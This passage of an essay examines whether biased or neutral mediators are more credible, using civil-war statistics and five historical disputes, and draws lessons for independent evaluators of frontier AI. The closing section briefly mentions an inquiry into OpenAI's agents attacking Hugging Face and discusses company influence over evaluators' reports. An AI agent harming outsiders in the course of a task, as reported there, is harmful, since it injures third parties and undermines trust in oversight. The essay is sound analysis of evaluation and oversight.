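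Other findings conflict with Savun's. Bonaudo reports that Rauchhaus examined 688 disputes since the Second World War and found that biased mediators could succeed but impartial ones generally did better. Katja Favretto found that great powers did best as mediators when they were either strongly biased or not biased at all. Favretto's explanation is that the parties expect a strongly biased power to enforce a settlement with its army and an unbiased one to look for terms both can accept, but don't know what to expect from a moderately biased one. Both roles are quite different from the mediator's role in Kydd's mechanism, where the mediator can offer only information.

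### Svensson's evidence from civil wars

Isak Svensson studied civil wars, where the two sides usually have very different powers. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson, 2013), a review of his own work, reports that mediators biased towards the government were particularly good at getting the two sides to sign a settlement. His data covered civil conflicts from 1989 to 2003, and he judged international mediators' bias by which side they had previously supported. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024) reports that mediators biased towards the rebels had no effect on the chance of an agreement.

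Svensson's explanation differs from Kydd's. A settlement often gives rebels new recognition and power, which the government fears they will misuse. The rebels can make their promises more convincing by accepting a mediator who favours the government. In this account, the mediator's bias helps because it protects the side with more to fear from the agreement, and the mediator does not have to reveal anything about whether either side will fight.

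Counting signed agreements gives a bare ceasefire the same weight as a detailed peace plan, so Svensson also examined the contents of 124 agreements from 1989 to 2004. Biased mediators were more likely than neutral ones to produce agreements with power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and security guarantees from outsiders. Mediators biased towards the rebels did better than those biased towards the government on political power-sharing and security guarantees. Which bias Svensson finds more useful therefore depends on whether he looks at the terms of an agreement or only at whether there is one.

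Svensson's measure of an agreement's quality relies on earlier research about which terms make peace last, rather than on how long each peace lasted. Whether an agreement counts as good also depends on what people want from it. For example, mediators who favoured the government were more likely to secure amnesties for the government's side. Svensson notes that an amnesty can make leaders more willing to stop fighting, but it also lets people who abused human rights go unpunished.

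Svensson's categories may understate what neutral mediators contributed. He counted mediation as biased if any mediator was biased, so some of the successes in that group came from teams that included neutral mediators. He thinks these mixed teams might be particularly effective. Neutral mediators can also help before an agreement is close, by starting talks or persuading a powerful ally of one side to take part.

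### How the choice of outcome changes the answer

Menninga studied mediation teams more directly, using attempts to mediate civil wars between 1989 and 2005. Almost half of the attempts involved more than one mediator. Teams in which each side had a sympathetic mediator were more likely to reach an agreement, but only if the team was small. This balance also affected whether an agreement stopped the violence, though not in the way Menninga had expected.

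Findings about mediators' methods also depend on which outcome is measured. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared styles of mediation in international crises from 1918 to 2001. "Manipulation", in which the mediator uses rewards and threats, had the strongest effect on whether the sides signed a formal agreement and on ending the crisis. "Facilitation", in which the mediator mainly helps the sides communicate, did most to reduce tension afterwards. Counting only agreements would have made manipulation look best and hidden this advantage of facilitation.

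Kydd's first model is about whether the listener believes the mediator, and none of these outcomes quite measures that. The two sides may sign a treaty because they are exhausted, or refuse to sign even though they believe the mediator. A direct test would need evidence of what leaders thought before and after hearing the mediator, which is much harder to collect for hundreds of disputes than treaty dates.

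### Which disputes get which mediators

Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, mediators are not assigned at random. In *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, Beber (2012) argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. He thinks unbiased countries would be more effective, but they have less at stake and so less reason to get involved. His evidence that biased mediators are less effective is qualitative, so it doesn't provide an estimate to compare with Savun's.

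Selection can make the better mediators look worse. Suppose neutral mediators do better on both easy and hard disputes, settling 60 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones, while biased mediators settle 50 and 20 per cent. If 80 per cent of the neutral mediators' disputes are hard and 80 per cent of the biased mediators' disputes are easy, the neutral mediators will settle 36 per cent overall and the biased ones 44 per cent, so someone who compared only the totals would wrongly recommend a biased mediator.

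Selection could also make neutral mediators look better than they are, if they avoided the hardest wars. Menninga says disputants tend to use mediation in the most difficult cases, which makes mediation look less effective. But Svensson found that insiders, such as religious leaders from the country at war, tended to choose the easiest conflicts, though these insiders still made a settlement more likely. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the number of deaths, but they can't easily adjust for a mediator's private sense that two leaders are ready to make peace.

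Disputants also choose whom to accept. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, finds that they will accept a biased mediator if there is a lot they don't know about each other and the bias is not too great. Once accepted, such a mediator can be as effective as an unbiased one. If that is right, the success of the biased mediators in a database is weak evidence of how well a more biased one would have done if imposed on both sides.

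The statistics therefore support the modest conclusion that bias doesn't prevent a mediator from succeeding, and seems to help in some civil wars. They don't establish that biased mediators are generally better than neutral ones, or that successful mediators succeeded because people believed them. The histories of individual disputes can provide more evidence of why a mediator succeeded.

### A limited lesson for AI evaluators

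None of these studies covers AI evaluation, so any lesson for it is an inference. The most useful lesson is that a report is more believable when it goes against the evaluator's known leaning. This idea comes most directly from Randall Calvert's 1985 model of political advice, which Kydd distinguishes from his own. Calvert's advisers tend to recommend one option rather than choosing whether to lie, so a recommendation of the other option is highly informative.

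Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's model has a serious problem. A friendly evaluator would report a problem 60 per cent of the time if there was one and 2 per cent of the time if there wasn't. A critical evaluator would do so 95 and 40 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the reader should then believe the following:

| What the evaluator reports | Chance of a serious problem if the evaluator is friendly | Chance of a serious problem if the evaluator is critical |
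|---|---|---|
| A serious problem | 88% | 37% |
| No serious problem | 9% | 2% |

Reports deserve the most trust when a friendly evaluator raises an alarm or a critical evaluator gives reassurance. This doesn't justify appointing friendly evaluators, because the one in the example fails to report four in ten problems.

The reader also has to know which way the evaluator leans, and people disagree about which way METR does. Readers who think METR is too close to Anthropic should find it especially believable when METR says that Anthropic's August risk report understated the pace of the company's research. METR's agreement that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low should be more convincing to readers who think its staff are inclined to worry about AI.

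The comparison with mediators fails when an evaluator can show its evidence. Kydd's mediator can only talk, but an evaluator can publish transcripts or a test that others can repeat. Which side the evaluator favors then matters much less, unless the company redacts so much that readers must rely on the evaluator's word nearly as much as Galtieri relied on Haig's.

An evaluator also doesn't have to broker an agreement. Kydd's neutral mediator is not credible because it wants peace and can get it by exaggerating. An evaluator who gains nothing from how people react to a report is more like the stranger giving the time, and neutrality should make them easier to believe.

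But some evaluators may care a great deal about how people react. An evaluator that cared only about preventing a catastrophe would have the neutral mediator's problem, because a warning could make a company more careful whatever the tests had found. The company would have more reason to believe an evaluator that also wanted to avoid unnecessary precautions. An evaluator could show this by saying publicly when a safeguard is not worthwhile, or when a danger it once warned about turned out to be small.

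## What neutral mediators achieved in five historical disputes

The history of a single dispute can sometimes show whether a mediator changed the outcome or arrived when both sides were ready to settle, because the participants may have said what they would have done without one. All five third parties below except the United States were broadly neutral.

| Dispute | What the third party wanted | What it could see | Its leverage |
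|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904–1905 | To establish the facts without starting a war | Evidence that Britain and Russia chose to supply | None, though Britain had its navy |
| Beagle Channel, 1978–1984 | Peace, and a diplomatic role for a new pope | What each side told it in confidence | Moral authority in two Catholic countries |
| Iran hostages, 1980–1981 | Prestige, and good relations with both sides | Both governments' positions, and the hostages themselves | Very little |
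| Camp David, 1978 | Peace, and less Soviet influence in the Middle East | Private talks with both leaders, and its own intelligence | Aid, weapons and alliances |
| Sri Lanka, from 2000 | Peace, and a reputation as a peacemaker | Reports from monitors on both sides of the front line | Little beyond modest aid |

### The Dogger Bank inquiry

At about 1 a.m. on 22 October 1904, Russian battleships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. They sank one trawler, killed two men and wounded six. Russian agents had warned Admiral Rozhestvensky that Japanese torpedo boats might attack, and he insisted that the boats had attacked.

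Britain demanded that the fleet stop at Vigo in Spain and put ashore the officers responsible. According to Lebow's *Accidentes y crisis* (1978), the Royal Navy gathered 28 battleships and 44 cruisers around Gibraltar, and the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, put the chance of war at 50 per cent. Russia thought it humiliating to let British officers take part in an investigation. The French ambassador in London, Paul Cambon, suggested an international inquiry, which the Tsar could accept more easily because he had promoted international arbitration. Russia's foreign minister presented the idea to the Tsar as his own.

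The Press Association's *The Crisis Over* reported at the time that Balfour announced the end of the crisis as soon as the Tsar agreed to an inquiry. The commission did not meet until January, so its findings could not have prevented a war. Britain and Russia avoided war by agreeing to the inquiry, under the threat of the British fleet.

Britain and Russia both had a say in who would judge them. Under their agreement, published in the Treaty Series as *Declaration Between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), each appointed one of its own senior naval officers to the commission. France and the United States each chose one more member. These four were to select the fifth, who was an Austrian admiral. The British and Russian governments shared the commission's costs. France was Russia's ally and had recently settled its colonial quarrels with Britain, so it had reason to stay on good terms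 with both.

The commission could not force anyone to produce evidence. Each government promised to supply it "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", and decided for itself what was possible. The Press Association's *The Russian Outrage* reports that in November the Russian Admiralty refused to let officers testify unless the agreement dropped a clause about blaming them. Britain threatened to act on its own. The two sides compromised on a clause that covered people of any nationality, so that it did not presume the Russians were guilty.

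Russia sent four officers to Paris, where each side's representatives cross-examined the other's witnesses, according to The Conversation's *Churkin's promise*. The commission also heard from British fishermen, so it did not have to rely on Russia's account. The physical evidence also suggested that there had been no Japanese attack. Several shells had hit a Russian cruiser, the *Aurora*, and the commissioners thought the flagship might have mistaken the cruiser for a torpedo boat.

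*Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905) contains a translation of the commissioners' report that the American ambassador in London sent to Washington. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that opening fire was "not justifiable" and that Rozhestvensky was responsible. The report included the Russian commissioner's dissent. All five commissioners agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. The majority said it didn't have enough evidence to determine why the ships had kept firing on one side.

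In the last paragraph of their report, the commissioners declared that none of this discredited the admiral's military qualities or his humanity. *The North Sea Outrage* (1905), a New Zealand newspaper report that drew on the French press, describes the bargaining over the text. The British commissioner wanted to write that Rozhestvensky "had no right to fire". His Russian colleague, Admiral Dubasov, said he would not sign a report containing those words, and the French commissioner persuaded the British and American admirals to give way. This account is second-hand and hostile to Russia, but plausible. The commission decided by majority vote, but the agreement called for every member to sign the report, which gave Dubasov more influence over the wording than his one vote did.

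The Spectator (1905) defended the last paragraph as accurate because Rozhestvensky had sincerely believed his ships were in danger. His sincerity justifies the remark about his humanity better than the one about his military qualities. Another Russian admiral had come across the same fishing fleet earlier that night, turned a searchlight on the nearest boats, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

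Russia paid £65,000 in compensation, but it might have done so regardless of the commission's findings. According to the Press Association's *North Sea Commission*, Russian representatives had offered to compensate the victims on 14 February, nearly two weeks before the report, while still arguing that the firing was justified. The findings mattered more to the fishermen, who worried most that people would think they had sheltered Japanese torpedo boats.

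Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the inquiry, though they could both be right. Lebow and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* credit France with suggesting it. The Conversation credits Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, with inventing its unusual form, which combined fact-finding with elements of a court martial.

Accounts of the commission's powers also differ. *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* (2016) describes it as having explicit authority over punishment, but the agreement mentions only responsibility and the degree of blame. According to Lebow, Russia promised that its own courts would punish anyone the commission found guilty.

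### The Vatican and the Beagle Channel

Argentina and Chile disputed three small islands at the southern tip of South America and rights to a large area of sea. In 1977 an arbitration court of five judges from the International Court of Justice awarded the islands to Chile. Argentina had agreed in advance to be bound by the result, but in January 1978 it declared the award void. By December both countries had mobilised. Argentina had reportedly planned to invade on the 22nd and postponed the attack for a day because of bad weather. On the 23rd, Pope John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy.

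Laudy, in *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*, interviewed negotiators from both countries, and all of them thought there would have been a war without the Pope. Arraes, in *The Beagle crisis revisited, 1978*, draws the same conclusion from Brazilian diplomatic sources. Agenzia Fides' *40 years after the Beagle conflict* (2024) also concludes this, though Fides is the Vatican's news agency. The negotiators had some reason to think the mediation mattered because they took part in it, but they came from both sides, and the invasion plans support their view.

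Chile had wanted a mediator that Argentina could not ignore, while Argentina wanted a neutral one, by which it meant one willing to set aside the ruling it had just lost. The Vatican suited both because it had no stake in the islands and great influence over the two countries' mostly Catholic populations. It did have other interests, since the Pope had been elected only in October and wanted to show leadership, and Latin America's bishops were about to hold a major conference.

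The Vatican was also well informed. Argentina's president had told the Pope's ambassador about the invasion plan. The US ambassador to Chile passed on American intelligence that the attack was imminent, which may have brought the Pope's intervention forward by a few critical days.

The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, flew back and forth between the two capitals until both governments agreed to mediation. When their foreign ministers arrived to sign the agreement on 8 January 1979, they found that he had added a promise not to use force. Argentina accepted the promise after much deliberation.

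In Rome, Samoré met the delegations separately, questioned them at length and passed on only part of what they told him. This let them be more candid than they would have been with each other. In *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, the economist Salamanca models a similar effect, in which people tell a mediator more if they know the mediator will make it less precise before passing it on.

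But despite Samoré's questioning, the Vatican seriously misjudged what Argentina would accept. In December 1980 the Pope proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share the resources of a large "Sea of Peace". Chile accepted quickly, but Argentina's military government wanted islands and found the proposal unacceptable. Francisco Orrego, a Chilean negotiator, suspected that one of the Argentine delegates had given the Vatican the wrong impression.

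Sources disagree on what Argentina did next. Keesing's *Beagle Channel Dispute* (1981) reports that Argentina told the Vatican on 25 March 1981 that it rejected the proposal. Laudy says Argentina sent a note expressing grave misgivings but never explicitly rejected the proposal. If Laudy is right, Argentina found it hard to refuse the Pope openly, even though it had no intention of accepting.

The talks then made little progress for nearly three years. In 1982 Argentina lost the Falklands War, which discredited its military rulers. Raúl Alfonsín, who had promised voters he would end the dispute with Chile, became president in December 1983. Within a year the two countries signed a treaty that left Chile with the islands and gave it a narrower strip of sea than it had wanted. Argentine negotiators told Laudy that no agreement had been possible before Alfonsín took office.

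The Pope probably prevented a war in 1978, but Argentina's return to democracy made the settlement possible. In between, the Vatican kept talks going through several crises, including the closure of the border in 1981. It also gave the two sides a draft, which a Chilean negotiator and an Argentine ambassador revised in The Hague in July 1983, dropping the shared sea. Their version became the basis of the treaty. Without the earlier mediation, Alfonsín might still have reached an agreement, but it would probably have taken longer.

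### Algeria and the American hostages in Iran

Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and held 52 Americans for 444 days. The United States froze about $12 billion in Iranian assets. Iran refused to negotiate directly with the United States, and each side feared that if it was the first to give up what it held, the other would not keep its word.

Algeria had good relations with Iran's revolutionary government and represented Iran's interests in Washington. From November 1980, its diplomats carried proposals between Washington and Tehran. They also questioned American officials closely about each offer so that they could explain it to the Iranians, along with the legal limits on what a US president could do. That December they visited the hostages.

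The final agreement, in January 1981, let Iran and the United States make the exchange without having to trust each other. The United States transferred nearly $8 billion of Iran's money to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that all 52 hostages had left Iran, the money could be released, and much of it went to repay Iran's loans. Algeria also issued the terms as its own declarations, which Iran and the United States each agreed to follow.

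Iran decided to settle for reasons other than Algeria's mediation. An Iranian envoy had discussed terms with American officials in West Germany in September 1980, before Algeria became the main intermediary. Iraq invaded Iran later that month, so Iran needed money and had more reason to end its dispute with the United States. The shah, whose return Iran had originally demanded, had died in July. Iran also had reason to finish before Ronald Reagan became president, since he might have offered worse terms. People still disagree about how much each of these pressures mattered. But to exchange the money and the hostages, the two governments still needed an intermediary they would both accept.

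### The United States at Camp David

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since the war of 1967. In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter brought Egypt's Anwar Sadat and Israel's Menachem Begin to Camp David, his country retreat, for 13 days. The United States had its own interests in the outcome and was closer to Israel than to Egypt. It was Israel's main supplier of weapons and wanted to keep Egypt from returning to its alliance with the Soviet Union.

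Sadat and Begin got on so badly that Carter soon kept them apart. His team wrote a single draft agreement, took it to each side for comments and revised it more than 20 times. When Sadat prepared to leave, Carter warned him that leaving would end his relationship with the United States. Israel agreed to give up its settlements and airfields in Sinai, and the United States later promised to help build two replacement airfields inside Israel. Congress approved nearly $5 billion in additional aid to the two countries, most of it in loans, to accompany the peace treaty of March 1979.

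Salamanca cites the treaty as an example of successful mediation, but Carter built on progress that Sadat and Begin had already made. Sadat had visited Jerusalem in November 1977, and the following month Begin offered to return Sinai to Egyptian sovereignty if Israel could keep the settlements and airfields. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the two leaders, who had already decided that peace was worth considerable political risk. Carter's threats and money helped to close the remaining gap. It is hard to see how a mediator without them could have replaced Israel's airfields.

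American leverage achieved much less for the Palestinians. The Camp David plan for self-government in the West Bank and Gaza was vague and never took effect. Carter believed Begin had promised to stop building settlements there during the talks on self-government, but Begin said he had agreed to only three months. Although Carter had been in the room, he could not establish afterwards what Begin had promised because they had not put it in writing.

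### Norway in Sri Lanka

The Tamil Tigers had been fighting since 1983 for a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka. Both the rebels and the government accepted Norway as a facilitator, and its role became public in 2000. Norway was far away, had no colonial history in the region and had little power to threaten or bribe either side. *It Takes Three to Tango* (Nissioti, 2022) cites a success rate of 56.8 per cent for mediators representing small governments like Norway's, against 23.8 per cent for those representing international organisations, though small governments may take on easier disputes.

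Norway helped the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers agree on a ceasefire in February 2002 and then hosted or arranged several rounds of talks. Monitors from five Nordic countries investigated complaints and recorded thousands of violations, most of them by the Tigers, but could not punish anyone. In 2006, after the European Union listed the Tigers as a terrorist organisation, the Tigers demanded that monitors from EU countries leave. Sweden, Finland and Denmark withdrew theirs, leaving only Norwegians and Icelanders. The government formally ended the ceasefire in January 2008 and destroyed the Tigers in May 2009, in an offensive that killed many thousands of civilians.

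Norway deserves only part of the credit for the ceasefire. The war had reached a stalemate, the economy had shrunk in 2001, and that December voters elected a government that wanted to negotiate. Norway also had limited responsibility for the ceasefire's failure. The Tigers left the talks in 2003, a faction broke away from them in 2004, and by 2006 the government had good reason to think it could win.

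Many Sinhalese nationalists thought Norway was biased towards the Tigers and too slow to condemn them. Other critics thought foreign governments had undermined the talks by treating the Tigers as terrorists while dealing with the government as a normal state. A mediator with more leverage might have imposed heavier consequences for violations, but neither side had wanted one, and both had accepted Norway partly because it was weak.

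### What moved the parties

Mediation requires consent, as Nissioti points out, but consent was nearly sufficient in only one of these disputes, the one between Iran and the United States. Both countries wanted to make the exchange and mainly lacked a safe way to do it. Norway also secured a ceasefire because both sides accepted its mediation, but their acceptance did not sustain the ceasefire once the government thought it would do better by fighting.

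Establishing the facts came closest to settling the dispute at the Dogger Bank, but even there Russia never accepted the central finding. It could still accept the outcome, because it only had to pay £65,000 and suffer some embarrassment. Argentina faced a much larger loss in 1977, and it rejected a ruling from five of the world's most senior judges. Similarly, the Nordic monitors' findings had little effect in Sri Lanka because neither side would give up a military advantage in response to them.

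Egypt and Israel needed inducements because each had to give up something valuable, and no finding of fact could compensate for that loss. The Dogger Bank inquiry also relied on pressure, but the threats came from Britain, which helped the commissioners remain neutral.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

An AI evaluator is more like the Dogger Bank commission than the mediators, because its job is to establish the facts, not arrange a deal. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face is especially similar. In both cases, a powerful organisation's agents had harmed an outsider, and investigators had to work out what the agents did and why.

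But OpenAI invited those investigators and agreed on the questions with them. Under the Dogger Bank rules, Hugging Face would have appointed one investigator, OpenAI another and uninvolved organisations the rest. The Dogger Bank commission could also assign blame, whereas METR's inquiry excluded OpenAI's safeguards. Britain got a broader mandate because it was willing to use its navy. An AI company that dislikes the proposed questions can decline to take part unless a law requires it to.

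Both inquiries depended on evidence from the party under investigation. The commission was in a better position because Britain had its own witnesses and damaged boats. Hugging Face also had records from its own systems, but outside evidence usually doesn't exist for a model that has never left the company. An evaluator can then check the company's account only against the company's records and what its staff say, so it matters a lot whether employees can speak freely.

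According to *The North Sea Outrage*, Dubasov told his fellow commissioners that he had proof of the suspicious boats but did not wish to produce it. The majority still found that there had been no torpedo boats. AI evaluators could likewise give no weight to evidence that a company does not disclose. This would be milder than the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend when a company refuses access without good reason.

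The 1905 report is a warning because the commissioners softened its wording to get a signature, much as METR and Redwood Research edited the tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI. It is also a useful model because readers could see which findings were unanimous, which had only majority support and what the Russian commissioner believed instead. An AI company that objects to a finding could likewise add its objection to the report under its own name and leave the evaluator's wording unchanged. Evaluators could also record their own disagreements in the report, such as those among METR's staff about how fast Anthropic was progressing.

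The timing of publication also matters. Three days before the report was complete, Reuters distributed a false summary that made it look like a defeat for Britain, which caused an uproar there until the full text appeared. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing at the same time as the company, as SecureBio tries to do.

Even during that uproar, according to *The North Sea Outrage*, people in Britain freely admitted that the report bound their country, because Britain had agreed to the commission. The public has made no such agreement with METR or Apollo Research, so someone who distrusts their results isn't breaking a commitment. The public has a great deal at stake in whether frontier AI is safe, but the companies choose the evaluators and negotiate their terms. A government could choose evaluators on the public's behalf, as Britain's government chose a commissioner after the attack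 on its fishermen, although people who distrust the government might not accept its choice either.
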